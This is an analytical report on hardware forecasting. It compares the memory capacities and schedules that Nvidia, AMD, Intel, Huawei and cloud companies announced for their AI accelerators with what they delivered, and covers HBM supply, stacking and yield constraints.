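On 1 April 2026, TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relayed a report in the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times that factory planning for Rubin Ultra assumed two compute dies instead of four. Four dies and their memory would have needed a package 7.5 to 8 times the reticle limit, which would have hurt yield and raised cost. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia postpones SOCAMM technology originally planned for Blackwell Ultra GB300* had cited a projection that the Rubin family would have 12 HBM4E stacks in 2027, on a base 5.5 times the reticle limit. That projection also listed 13 TB per second of bandwidth, the figure Nvidia had given for the ordinary Rubin, so its figures may mix two products. If the 5.5 figure is right, though, Nvidia's four-die design needed a base at least a third larger than the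 projected packaging would provide.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly scaled back to dual-die design* described how Nvidia might work around the problem by placing two two-die packages side by side on one board, in a "2+2" arrangement, so that compute and memory would not fall. The board's totals could stay the same even though each package loses half of its compute and memory.

The capacities that circulated in June show the same confusion of units. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Rubin & Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design/Spec Issues* passed on rumours that Nvidia had cut the stacks from 16-high to 12-high because of yield problems at Micron and SK hynix. It gave the new total as 768 GB, a quarter less than announced and 2.66 times the ordinary Rubin's. But 768 GB takes sixteen stacks, and the article described a package with only two compute dies and eight stacks, so the total is for two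 packages. One package would hold 384 GB, or 1.33 times Rubin's memory. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), published on 2 June, also gave 384 GB for 2027.

SemiAnalysis then reported, around the end of June, that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, SemiAnalysis attributed the cancellation to manufacturing concerns and said that the replacement would have eight HBM4E stacks and about half the original's performance. Tom's Hardware warned that the information was unofficial.

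Nvidia's only public reply came a few days later, when Tom's Hardware asked about a reported delay to the rack that was to house Rubin Ultra. A representative said "Our roadmap is intact" and would not elaborate. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) points out that this could refer to the original roadmap or to one Nvidia had already changed, so the reply neither confirms nor denies the smaller package.

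The announced design had four memory stacks per compute die, and so does the two-die version. The reduction in memory per die therefore comes entirely from lower capacity per stack, not from halving the package.

### Shorter stacks and smaller dies

At the end of July, TrendForce's *Rubin Ultra HBM Specs in Flux as Supply Tightens* (2026) reported to subscribers that Nvidia was considering four memory configurations. TrendForce published a public summary on 4 August in *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026). The options were 12-high HBM4E, 8-high HBM4E, 12-high HBM4 and 8-high HBM4, and Nvidia had not yet chosen one. TrendForce gave no capacities, but they can be calculated from eight stacks per package, 4 GB dies for HBM4E and the 3 GB dies that Micron uses in its HBM4 for Rubin.

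A few days later, The Information's *Nvidia Weighs Radical Idea* (2026) reported that Nvidia had tested at least three versions of Rubin Ultra, some with less memory than announced, citing three people with direct knowledge of the tests. Tom's Hardware's summary of the report gave capacities of 192 and 256 GB and said that some versions used fewer than 16 stacks and some used HBM4. Both capacities match TrendForce's 8-high options. This does not prove that Nvidia tested 8-high stacks, because four 12-high stacks of 4 GB dies would also give 192 GB. However, a package with only four stacks would lose half its bandwidth, and no report suggests one.

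| Version | Who gave it | Stacks × dies × GB per die | GB per package | Compute dies per package | GB per compute die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Rubin, for comparison | Nvidia, March 2025 | 8 × 12 × 3 | 288 | 2 | 144 |
| Rubin Ultra as announced | Nvidia, March 2025 | 16 × 16 × 4 | 1,024 | 4 | 256 |
| 12-high HBM4E | TrendForce, June 2026 | 8 × 12 × 4 | 384 | 2 | 192 |
| 12-high HBM4 | TrendForce, August 2026 | 8 × 12 × 3 | 288 | 2 | 144 |
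| 8-high HBM4E | TrendForce, August 2026 | 8 × 8 × 4 | 256 | 2 | 128 |
| 8-high HBM4 | TrendForce, August 2026 | 8 × 8 × 3 | 192 | 2 | 96 |

The reported versions hold 19% to 38% of the announced memory per package, or 38% to 75% per compute die. On either measure, the two 8-high versions would have 11% and 33% less memory than the ordinary Rubin they are meant to succeed, as Kwon (2026) calculated in the Korean press article *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*. The smallest version would have 192 GB, the same as the B200.

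TrendForce's history of the design conflicts with Nvidia's. It says that 12-high HBM4E was the baseline from 2025 until the middle of 2026, but 16 stacks of twelve 4 GB dies hold only 768 GB, not a terabyte. Nvidia's engineers may have already settled on a shorter stack while its public figure stayed the same, or TrendForce may have projected the mid-2026 plan back onto 2025. If TrendForce's account is right, the announced capacity was out of date well before the tray was shown, and forecasters who treated the tray as fresh confirmation were misled.

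Not all of the August reports are independent. Kwon and Tom's Hardware both took the sample capacities from The Information, so they add no new evidence. TrendForce published before The Information did, and SemiAnalysis had commented on a possible memory downgrade earlier still, so these three may have separate contacts. On 8 September the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES published *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026), which described a move from 12-high to 8-high stacks. That would narrow the range to 192 or 256 GB, depending on the memory generation, though Wang presented it as a reported shift, not a final decision.

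### Why Nvidia would accept less memory

TrendForce gives two supply-side reasons for the revision. Memory makers expect to be short of DRAM in 2027, which limits how many wafers they can give to HBM. It is also uncertain when 12-high HBM4E will pass Nvidia's tests and how many good stacks the makers will produce. The Information's sources also named the DRAM shortage as part of the reason.

An 8-high HBM4E stack uses a third fewer DRAM dies than a 12-high one and is easier to bond, so it eases the shortage and the yield problem, but it still depends on HBM4E passing its tests on time. Falling back to 12-high HBM4 removes that dependence but saves much less DRAM. Only 8-high HBM4 helps with all three problems, but it has the smallest capacity and slower wires. Nvidia's final choice should therefore show which constraint mattered most to the company.

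On the demand side, TrendForce says Nvidia's first priority for Rubin Ultra is faster memory input and output and its second is shipping more units, with capacity after both. TrendForce expects any capacity cut to come from using fewer layers in each stack. This makes engineering sense, because a stack has the same number of data wires whatever its height. Removing four dies from a 12-high stack reduces its capacity by a third without reducing bandwidth, while removing a whole stack reduces both.

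With HBM4E, the smaller eight-stack package could roughly match the bandwidth of the original. The rack announced in March 2025 worked out at about 32 TB per second for each 16-stack package, which requires only about 7.8 gigabits per second on each wire if HBM4E keeps HBM4's 2,048 data wires per stack. TrendForce says that HBM4E, if it arrives on schedule, would let Rubin Ultra run at 14 to 16 gigabits. At those speeds eight stacks deliver about 29 to 33 TB per second, which would give each compute die nearly twice as much bandwidth as in the original. With HBM4, which TrendForce expects to reach only 11 to 12 gigabits, the total would be about 23 to 25 TB per second, still above the 19.2 that Nvidia now lists for Rubin.

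Nvidia had reportedly made a similar trade-off two months earlier with the memory attached to the central processor. Each Vera Rubin Superchip, a board that pairs one Vera CPU with two Rubin packages, carries LPDDR5X, a type of low-power DRAM (LPDRAM) developed for phones, in small plug-in modules called SOCAMMs. On 10 June TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026) reported that Nvidia had decided to halve the capacity of these modules. Under early allocation plans, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron would supply only about 60% of the LPDRAM that Nvidia estimated it would need in 2027. With half as much memory on each board, the same allocation would be enough for about 120% of the planned boards. TrendForce says Nvidia wanted the extra Vera CPUs partly for racks that contain no accelerators.

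This cut leaves the HBM figure unchanged, so a score based on memory per package would not reflect it. In March 2025, Nvidia listed 75 TB of "fast memory" for the Rubin rack, including both HBM and CPU memory. Subtracting the 20.7 TB of HBM leaves about 54 TB for the 36 CPUs. If Nvidia halves that, the rack's total falls by more than a third, to about 48 TB. A forecaster who used the 75 TB total, for example to estimate how much of a model's KV cache could spill over from HBM into CPU memory, would be wrong even though Rubin's figure of 288 GB of HBM per package was exactly right.

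### A failed plan or a deliberate trade

The reduction can be read as a failed plan or as Nvidia's choice to build more accelerators with scarce memory. The order of the reports helps distinguish these explanations because the causes did not all appear at once.

The fall from 16 stacks to eight looks like a manufacturing failure. The first reports of the two-die package, in April, attributed the change to package size and yield, and SemiAnalysis also attributed it to manufacturing in June. A DRAM shortage does not explain the loss of two compute dies. The step from 16-high to 12-high stacks also looks involuntary, if the rumours of yield problems are right. Together, these two changes cut the package's memory from 1,024 to 384 GB, which accounts for 640 GB of the 768 GB it would lose if it fell to 256 GB.

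The trade explains the remaining step, from 12-high to 8-high, much better. TrendForce describes several workable versions under evaluation at once, and Nvidia could keep the bandwidth it cares about most while filling 50% more packages with the same number of DRAM dies. Kwon reports that Nvidia and SK hynix had agreed to develop HBM4 and HBM4E jointly in several configurations, which suggests that Nvidia wanted a range to choose from. Supply still constrained the choice. TrendForce called the Vera cut a compromise driven by supply, and with ample memory Nvidia would have had much less reason to make either cut.

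A TrendForce forecast weakens the claim that Nvidia is seeking volume. *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates* (28 August 2026) predicted that Rubin Ultra would make up a relatively small share of Nvidia's 2027 rack shipments, and the ordinary Rubin the largest, because Nvidia was still settling Rubin Ultra's memory and server design. Saving memory on a product that ships in small numbers frees few memory dies. The saving would matter more in 2028, or if Nvidia applied it to the ordinary Rubin.

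The tests may also serve as a bargaining tool. Buyers and memory makers were negotiating 2027 supply from the second quarter of 2026, and TrendForce expected HBM contract prices to rise several times over. A customer that can show a working 192 GB version can credibly threaten to buy less. No source reports that Nvidia is using the samples this way, but the possibility is another reason not to treat a tested configuration as a planned product. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, instead saw the shortage giving suppliers more leverage over the 2027 build-out and forcing buyers to reconsider how many GPUs they need.

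The score does not depend on the reason for the revision. If Rubin Ultra ships with 256 GB, its capacity ratio will be 0.25, half of Pascal's score and the lowest in Nvidia's record. The ratio would be 0.38 at 384 GB and 0.19 at 192 GB. A ratio per compute die is also worth recording, because a forecaster who counts compute by the die would otherwise attribute the effect of a packaging change to the memory plan. That ratio would be 0.50 at 256 GB, 0.75 at 384 GB and 0.38 at 192 GB. Until Nvidia publishes a specification, 192 to 384 GB per package is a reasonable range, and 256 GB is the best single guess if Wang's report holds and HBM4E qualifies in time.

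The four-die design may still reach customers under another name, much as the 32 GB promised for Pascal arrived with Volta. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (17 November 2026) describes an accelerator for scientific computing, due in 2028, with more than 50,000 CUDA cores, the small arithmetic units on Nvidia's chips. Rubin has 28,672 on two dies, so a chip built from the same dies would need four of them. Tom's Hardware, which had earlier reported the cancellation of "the four-die Rubin Ultra", compared the new chip's layout to it but cited no new evidence that Nvidia had revived the design. Nvidia gave no HBM capacity for the new chip.

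## Memory roadmaps of AMD, Intel, Huawei and the cloud companies

Besides Nvidia, only AMD, the second-largest seller of AI accelerators, has announced the memory of several successive products in advance and then delivered it. Intel cancelled the product for which it had promised the most memory, and most of Huawei's announced chips are not due yet. The cloud companies say little about their chips until the hardware is nearly ready, so their announcements are easy to get right and their accuracy is of little use to forecasters.

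### AMD from the MI300X to the MI355X

AMD sells its data-centre accelerators under the Instinct brand. The figures below come from the company, directly or through press accounts of its presentations.

| Product (date of announcement) | Announced memory, bandwidth | Promised for (lead time) | Delivered figures | Capacity ratio | Bandwidth ratio | Slip, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X (June 2023) | 192 GB, 5.2 TB/s | fourth quarter 2023 (6 months) | 192 GB, 5.3 TB/s | 1.0 | 1.02 | 0 |
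| MI325X (June 2024) | 288 GB, 6 TB/s | fourth quarter 2024 (6 months) | 256 GB, 6 TB/s | 0.89 | 1.0 | 0 to +3 |
| MI350 series (June 2024) | 288 GB, no bandwidth | 2025 (18 months) | 288 GB, 8 TB/s (MI355X) | 1.0 | – | 0 or early |
| MI400 series (June 2025) | 432 GB, 19.6 TB/s | 2026 (18 months) | 432 GB, 23.3 TB/s (MI455X) | 1.0 | 1.19 | −3 |
| MI450X (November 2026) | 288 GB, 23.3 TB/s | no date | – | – | – | – |

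AMD kept to its short-range roadmap for the MI300X. Data Center Dynamics' *AMD's Instinct MI300X GPU targets generative AI workloads* reported in June 2023 that the chip would have up to 192 GB of memory and that key customers would get samples in the third quarter. TweakTown's *AMD Instinct MI300X accelerator for AI revealed*, which confuses the chip with the related MI300A, put full production in the fourth quarter. In December, AMD (2023) was offering a platform of eight MI300X packages with 1.5 TB of memory, or 192 GB each. A footnote in AMD's *Advancing AI Keynote* lists the same capacity.

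AMD then missed its memory target on a product that looked easier, the MI325X, which reused the MI300X's compute silicon and replaced its memory with HBM3E. Smith (2024) reported in June, in *AMD Plans Massive Memory Instinct MI325X for Q4'24, Lays Out Accelerator Roadmap*, that it would have up to 288 GB, from eight 12-high stacks of 36 GB. By the October launch, AMD had cut this to 256 GB. It told reporters that its targets had changed and that the smaller capacity suited the market better, according to HotHardware's *AMD Launches Instinct MI325X AI Accelerator, Reveals MI355X AI Powerhouse*. *AMD explains Instinct accelerator MI355X and cuts memory in MI325X* reports that when heise online asked for reasons, AMD also said that better software could manage with slightly less memory. The outlet found this implausible and guessed that 36 GB stacks had become too expensive or had sold out.

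Another possibility is that AMD kept the tall 36 GB stacks and switched off a ninth of each one, which would let it use stacks with some faulty memory. That would leave 32 GB in each of the eight stacks, or 256 GB in total. No whole number of 3 GB dies adds up to 32 GB, and a fall to 8-high stacks would have left only 192 GB. No source confirms that AMD did this, but it would explain why the MI325X lost 11% of its memory when a change of stack height normally removes a quarter or a third.

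A small cut can still matter to a buyer. Smith noted that AMD treated the original capacity as a threshold, because eight packages, with 2.3 TB in total, could run a trillion-parameter model. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 2,000 GB. Eight packages of 288 GB would have left 304 GB for the KV cache and everything else, while eight of 256 GB leave 48 GB.

The MI325X's availability date is harder to score than its memory capacity. According to heise online, servers with eight MI325X packages were to be available as soon as production started in the fourth quarter of 2024, but partners would not have single accelerators until the first quarter of 2025.

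AMD had also promised 288 GB for the next generation, the MI350 series, and it delivered that capacity. Tom's Hardware's *AMD reveals core specs for Instinct MI355X CDNA4 AI accelerator* previewed the MI355X in October 2024 with up to 288 GB of memory and 8 TB per second of bandwidth, due in the second half of 2025. The launch specification in Converge Digest's *AMD Lays Out Full Stack Vision for AI Infrastructure* matches both numbers. The 288 GB promise therefore scored 0.89 for 2024 and 1.0 for 2025. In June 2024 memory makers were only beginning to sell 12-high, 36 GB stacks, and Micron had already sold out its HBM for the year. A year later Nvidia was using 12-high stacks as well.

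### What AMD has shipped of the MI400 series

AMD's June 2024 roadmap listed the MI400 series for 2026 without a memory figure. A year later, on the day it launched the MI350 series, AMD announced that the MI400 series would have 432 GB of HBM4 with 19.6 TB per second of bandwidth, according to TweakTown's *AMD's next-gen Instinct MI400 GPU confirmed*. The first MI400 chip, the MI455X, launched on 23 July 2026. AMD's specification page for it lists 432 GB in 12 stacks, which works out to 36 GB per stack, or twelve 3 GB dies.

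In July Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said that Helios, the rack that holds 72 of these packages, had entered full production and would ship from the end of the third quarter (Herald Business, *AMD launches next-gen AI rack Helios with Samsung HBM4, challenging Nvidia*, 2026). On 3 November she told analysts that AMD had shipped the MI455X in volume during the third quarter and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first racks running (Kovar, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, 2026). Supermicro began shipping Helios systems early that month, and HPE followed, according to a joint press release from HPE and AMD.

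By December 2026, customers had the MI455X with the full 432 GB. The capacity ratio is 1.0, and the slip is minus three months because the promise covered the whole year. Earlier in 2026, AMD had denied a report that the chip was running late, according to a headline on 3DTested's *Instinct MI450X* page. The shipments support that denial as far as the start date is concerned.

AMD publishes no unit sales for Instinct products, and its data-centre revenue also includes server processors. The Korea Herald's *Samsung supplies HBM4 as AMD's Helios enters production* reports that the large orders from OpenAI, Oracle and Anthropic run on schedules extending into 2027. The only public evidence of how much AMD shipped in the third quarter is Su's statement that it shipped "in volume", which could mean a few hundred racks or several thousand.

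AMD kept to its planned capacity by adding stacks without making them taller. The MI455X uses the same 12-high, 36 GB stack as Rubin, but has twelve of them instead of eight. This moved the risk from memory makers to packaging. AMD succeeded in packaging twelve stacks, while Nvidia reportedly gave up on sixteen for Rubin Ultra. AMD also had a willing supplier in Samsung, whose memory it had kept buying while Samsung was failing Nvidia's tests.

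More stacks also made the bandwidth easier to reach. Twelve HBM4 stacks have 24,576 data wires, so each wire had to carry about 6.4 gigabits per second for AMD's original 19.6 TB per second, and 7.6 for the 23.3 TB per second it delivered. Both rates are below the 8 gigabits per second in JEDEC's standard. Nvidia used eight stacks, so it needed 10.7 gigabits per second on each wire to reach 22 TB per second.

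AMD raised its memory bandwidth figure only after Nvidia had passed it. In January 2026 AMD was still giving 1.4 petabytes per second for the 72-package rack, or about 19.6 TB/s per package, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD touts Instinct MI430X, MI440X, and MI455X AI accelerators*. By July it had raised the per-package figure to 23.3 TB/s, which let Su claim a 6% lead over Rubin. Nvidia's cut to 19.2 TB/s in September widened that lead to 21%. A forecaster who took both companies' January figures as final would have wrongly put Rubin ahead.

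In November AMD added the MI450X, which has the same compute as the MI455X but less memory, with 288 GB in eight stacks (Peddie, 2026, *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*). AMD presents it as a cheaper choice for models that do not need the larger memory, and has given neither a price nor a shipping date. It uses a third fewer HBM stacks than the MI455X, which would help a company short of memory, though AMD has not given scarcity as a reason. Forecasts of the memory shipped on AMD accelerators in 2027 now need to assume a mix of the two chips. If a third of the Helios packages are MI450X, the average memory per package is 384 GB.

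The MI450X's bandwidth is more doubtful than its capacity. AMD lists 23.3 TB per second for this chip too, and its eight memory stacks would have to run at about 11.4 gigabits per second per wire to deliver that. This is faster than the speed Nvidia promised for Rubin in January and withdrew in September, probably because of a lack of supply.

The status of the MI400 series varies by model. The MI430X, a version for scientific computing with 432 GB of memory, was part of the July launch, but Peddie reports that AMD expects it to be available in 2027. AMD presented the MI440X in January, but neither the July launch statement from AMD (2026) nor Peddie's account of the November line-up includes it. AMD has not announced a cancellation, but forecasts should count no MI440X units until it ships, as with Rubin CPX.

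### Intel's Falcon Shores and survivorship bias

Intel had three successive plans for Falcon Shores. At an investor meeting in February 2022, it described a product due in 2024 that would combine ordinary processor cores and graphics cores in a single socket, with more than five times the memory capacity and bandwidth of then-current platforms. Intel did not specify which platform it was using for comparison, so the target could not be converted into gigabytes. In March 2023, the company cancelled Rialto Bridge, an accelerator planned for release before Falcon Shores, and moved Falcon Shores to 2025.

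Two months later Intel dropped the processor cores, at least for the first version. Jeff McVeigh, who then ran its supercomputing business, conceded that combining the two kinds of chip had been premature. Intel also gave its first usable memory figures, up to 288 GB of HBM3 with a bandwidth of 9.8 TB per second. On 30 January 2025 Michelle Johnston Holthaus, Intel's interim co-chief executive, told investors that the company would not sell Falcon Shores but would use it as an internal test chip and concentrate on its successor, Jaguar Shores.

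Like Rubin CPX, Falcon Shores has no capacity ratio. It had slipped twelve months by the time Intel gave up on releasing it. The 288 GB in Intel's 2023 plan still matched the memory of leading accelerators in 2025, when AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B300 both arrived with exactly that much. But an estimate of Intel's output based on that plan would have counted chips that never existed.

Leaving a cancelled chip like Falcon Shores out of the record creates survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. AMD's four scored capacities average 0.97. Adding Falcon Shores with a delivered value of zero lowers the average to 0.78. A dataset built from today's product pages has this bias because companies remove cancelled chips from them. It would include the MI325X's 32 GB shortfall but omit the 288 GB that Falcon Shores never delivered.

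Neither average is right for every purpose, because they answer different questions. The 0.97 estimates how much of the announced memory a chip will have if it ships. The 0.78 estimates how much of the announced memory reaches customers at all, and it is the product of two terms:

expected ratio = share of products that ship × average ratio of those that ship = 4/5 × 0.97 = 0.78

Keeping the terms separate is safer than using the combined figure. Five products are too few to estimate a cancellation rate, and the rate surely differs between market leaders and companies trying to enter the market. To estimate the share of products that ship, a forecaster has to list each product on the day it is announced and never remove it. The list should include Rubin CPX and the MI440X.

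Cancelling Falcon Shores removes its whole contribution from a forecast of Intel's sales but only part of it from a forecast of global compute. Customers who would have bought it may buy Nvidia or AMD accelerators instead, and the memory makers can sell the same HBM to other companies.

Intel's other accelerator, Gaudi 3, launched in September 2024 with 128 GB of HBM2E, the amount Intel had announced that April. Its capacity ratio is therefore 1.0, but the ratio doesn't measure sales. In October Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive, told investors that Gaudi would miss its 2024 revenue target of $500 million, and blamed the change of product generation and software difficulties.

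### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei published its first multi-year accelerator roadmap in September 2025, when Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, presented four chips at the company's conference in Shanghai. The chips use HBM that Huawei says it developed itself. The United States had barred exports of HBM to China in December 2024, so Huawei could not rely on parts from SK hynix, Samsung or Micron.

| Chip | Promised for | Lead time | Planned memory | Planned bandwidth |
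|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | first quarter 2026 | 6 months | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | fourth quarter 2026 | 15 months | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960 | fourth quarter 2027 | 27 months | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | fourth quarter 2028 | 39 months | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |

The two 950 chips use the same compute die but different memory. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory for reading long inputs and running recommendation systems, while the 950DT has faster memory for training and generating output.

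The 950PR appeared on schedule in March 2026 on the Atlas 350 accelerator card. The press reported that the card has 112 GB of memory, a ratio of 0.88 to the planned 128 GB. The score uses the reported figure, but the full chip could still hold 128 GB, because 112 GB may be only the memory that software can use, or the card may have part of its memory switched off. The 950DT has no score yet because its window runs to the end of December 2026.

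The 960 is the riskier promise because it doubles the memory of the 950DT in a year, and Huawei has to obtain that memory from a domestic supply chain with a short record in HBM. This makes it more like Pascal and Rubin Ultra than like the MI355X, which reached 288 GB with stacks that three experienced makers were already selling or about to sell. The 970 is planned to have the same capacity as the 960 and 50% more bandwidth.

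### Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Cloud companies design accelerators mainly for their own data centres. They have little reason to publish a roadmap, because they have fewer outside customers to reassure than Nvidia does and can brief their suppliers in private. The memory figures they do announce in advance are usually accurate. Google announced Ironwood, its seventh-generation Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in April 2025 with 192 GB of memory and said it would be available later that year. It became generally available in November with the same amount of memory.

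Amazon gave slightly more notice. In November 2023 it said that Trainium2 would have three times the memory of the first Trainium, which had 32 GB, and arrive in 2024. The chip became generally available in December 2024 with 96 GB. For Trainium3, Amazon announced a date of late 2025, which it met, but no memory capacity, so the finished chip's 144 GB can't be compared with a forecast.

Microsoft has the clearest documented delay. It unveiled its first accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023 but did not publish its memory capacity, 64 GB, until August 2024. In June 2025 The Information reported that the next chip, codenamed Braga, had been delayed by at least six months, from 2025 into 2026, because of design changes, staff shortages and high turnover. Microsoft launched it in January 2026 as Maia 200, with 216 GB. That date is consistent with the report, but Microsoft had not publicly committed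 to a launch date, so the delay is known only because insiders told The Information about it.

In its August 2026 note on Rubin Ultra, TrendForce said that several cloud companies were also considering less HBM for their next in-house accelerators, but it did not name the companies or the chips. The report is plausible, since cloud firms and server makers had already reduced the ordinary memory in their servers during the first half of 2026, and the DRAM shortage affects every buyer of HBM. If Google or Amazon removes a third of the memory from a chip whose capacity it has never announced, the eventual datasheet will not reveal the cut. Forecasters often rely on analysts' estimates for these chips, and TrendForce's report puts those estimates in doubt.

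### The count across these firms

The table counts products whose outcome is known by December 2026. A hit is a product that arrived with the announced memory, and a slip is a change of six months or more to a planned date.

| Firm | Hits | Cuts | Slips | Cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 3 (MI300X, MI355X, MI455X) | 1 (MI325X) | 0 | 0 |
| Intel | 1 (Gaudi 3) | 0 | 1 (Falcon Shores) | 2 (Rialto Bridge, Falcon Shores) |
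| Huawei | 0 | 1 (950PR, reported) | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 1 (Ironwood) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amazon | 1 (Trainium2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 0 | 1 (Maia 200, reported) | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Falcon Shores appears twice, so the twelve entries describe eleven products. The table omits the MI440X because AMD has not said what became of it.

Both cuts were small, about an eighth or less, and both came on products announced only six months before release. None of these firms has shipped a chip with only half its planned memory, as Nvidia did with Pascal. Plans made further ahead are the larger risk. Only two products with a known or reported outcome had a memory capacity announced more than thirty months ahead. Intel cancelled one, Falcon Shores, and Nvidia has reportedly cut the memory of the other, Rubin Ultra, by more than half. Huawei's 970 has the longest lead, at 39 months.

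## Memory makers' roadmaps for high-bandwidth memory

Nvidia and AMD can deliver the memory they announce only if SK hynix, Samsung or Micron can make the stacks, so each accelerator roadmap depends on a memory roadmap with its own dates. Those dates are easy to misread because a memory maker may announce the same product separately when it finishes the design, ships samples, wins a customer's approval and starts volume production. The whole process has taken as little as seven months, but Samsung once needed nineteen months for Nvidia's approval alone.

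### From a standard to usable supply

A JEDEC standard fixes the number of data wires and the permitted stack heights, which lets a chip designer plan a package before choosing a memory supplier, but suppliers do not wait for the standard to be published. SK hynix finished its first HBM3 design three months before JEDEC (2022) published the HBM3 standard in January 2022, and it shipped HBM4 samples a month before the HBM4 standard appeared in April 2025.

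The customer then tests the samples, which is called qualification. Nvidia's tests have at least two steps. According to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Stumbles Again on NVIDIA's 12-Hi HBM3E Validation* (2025), Samsung's stack reportedly passed a bare-die certification in May 2025 but still had to pass a test of the full package, and in June it failed for the third time. Nvidia can also add a second certification phase after first approving a supplier, which gives slower suppliers time to catch up.

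Each customer qualifies memory separately, so one chip designer can buy a part that another has not approved. Nvidia's decision matters most because it buys the most. The Korea Times' *Nvidia's weakening AI chip dominance to benefit Samsung* (2026) cites a TrendForce estimate that Nvidia accounts for 58% of global HBM demand in 2026, down from 66% in 2025.

"Mass production" is the supplier's own label for the next stage, and it can cover anything from a first production batch to full output. The usable supply also depends on yield, the share of stacks that work:

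usable stacks = DRAM dies ÷ dies per stack × stack yield

### Why taller stacks are hard

The dies in a stack connect through thousands of vertical wires called through-silicon vias (TSVs), and the stack has to fit within a height limit set by JEDEC. Patel and colleagues explain that this limit was 720 micrometres for years, so memory makers added layers by thinning the dies and narrowing the gaps between them. Thin dies warp and break more easily, and at twelve layers the makers had nearly run out of room. JEDEC then raised the limit to 775 micrometres, which makes sixteen layers possible. Going higher is difficult because 775 micrometres is the thickness of a standard silicon wafer, and the processor beside the stack has to be equally tall.

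Hybrid bonding would make memory stacks shorter by joining the dies directly, without the solder bumps that now separate them. Memory makers discussed it for HBM4 and then postponed it to HBM4E. SK hynix's first HBM4E samples still use its older bump-based method, according to ANI's *SK hynix Ships HBM4E Samples to Fuel AI Race* (2026).

SK hynix's method melts the solder in batches and then fills the gaps with a moulding compound in one step. Samsung and Micron put a film between the layers and bond each layer separately with heat and pressure. Patel and colleagues consider SK hynix's process faster and better at removing heat. Both methods depend on specialised bonding machines. Hanmi, a Korean toolmaker, supplied all of SK hynix's machines until late 2024. After SK hynix ordered from a rival, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's factories in April 2025. Patel and colleagues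 thought that without the engineers, SK hynix's shipments would have stopped within weeks or months.

Heat collects at the bottom of a stack. In *Hot Chips 2016*, Smith (2016) reported a warning from the chip designer Xilinx that the lowest layers of an 8-high stack would be hard to cool with air, and that temperature differences between layers would cause further problems. Xilinx wanted HBM that could run at more than 95°C. Power also has to reach the top of the stack, and DRAM uses a lot of power to refresh its stored data. In HBM3E, SK hynix used almost six times as many TSVs for power as before. According to Patel and colleagues, HBM faults are the most common cause of GPU failures in large data centres.

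Bonding losses multiply with each layer, so a taller stack also wastes more dies. The table shows how much memory remains from 1,000 working 3 GB dies at two success rates per bond.

| Success rate per bond | 8-high | 12-high | 16-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% yield, 2,770 GB | 89% yield, 2,660 GB | 85% yield, 2,550 GB |
| 97% | 78% yield, 2,350 GB | 69% yield, 2,080 GB | 61% yield, 1,840 GB |

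*Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%* (Chen, 2026) reported that Samsung had reached a "reliability yield" above 70% in internal tests. If that meant 70% of 12-high stacks worked, about 97% of bonds would have succeeded. At that rate, 16-high stacks would supply 11% less memory than 12-high stacks made from the same number of dies, and 8-high stacks would supply 13% more. However, "reliability yield" may cover something narrower, and the calculation leaves out dies that fail before stacking, which Patel and colleagues consider the bigger problem.

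### What the standards permit and what ships

JEDEC's limits have always exceeded what the factories deliver. The table compares the largest stack each standard allowed with the largest that Nvidia or AMD had shipped on an accelerator by December 2026.

| Standard | Largest stack permitted | Largest stack shipped | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 (2018 update) | 12-high, 24 GB | 8-high, 16 GB (80 GB A100) | 0.67 |
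| HBM3 (2022) | 12-high, 48 GB, with 16-high and 64 GB reserved for later | 12-high, 36 GB (B300, MI355X) | 0.75, or 0.56 against 64 GB |
| HBM4 (2025) | 16-high, 64 GB | 12-high, 36 GB (Rubin, MI455X) | 0.56 |

The HBM2 limit comes from Techgage's *JEDEC's HBM update 12 layer 24GB stack of memory*. JEDEC capped HBM3 stacks at 48 GB by leaving 16-high stacks for a future extension, according to Tom's Hardware's *HBM3 Spec Reaches 819 GBps of Bandwidth and 64GB of Capacity*, though many accounts give the maximum as 64 GB. The shipped figure in the HBM3 row is for HBM3E, the faster version of HBM3. The largest HBM4 stacks on sale hold no more than the largest HBM3E stacks.

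TrendForce reported in November 2024 that SK hynix had unveiled a 48 GB, 16-high HBM3E stack and would send out samples in the first half of 2025. No Nvidia or AMD accelerator has shipped with it. The B300 and the MI355X, the obvious candidates, both use 12-high stacks, and the suppliers have since moved their 16-high work to HBM4. SK hynix and Micron have sent customers samples of 16-high HBM4, while Samsung still describes its own version as a future product, according to Centrum.cz's *Hynix s výrobou HBM4 v dohledné době nezačne*. A forecaster who read the 2024 announcement as a plan for 2025 accelerators would have overestimated memory per stack by a third.

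### HBM3, expected by 2020 and delivered in 2022

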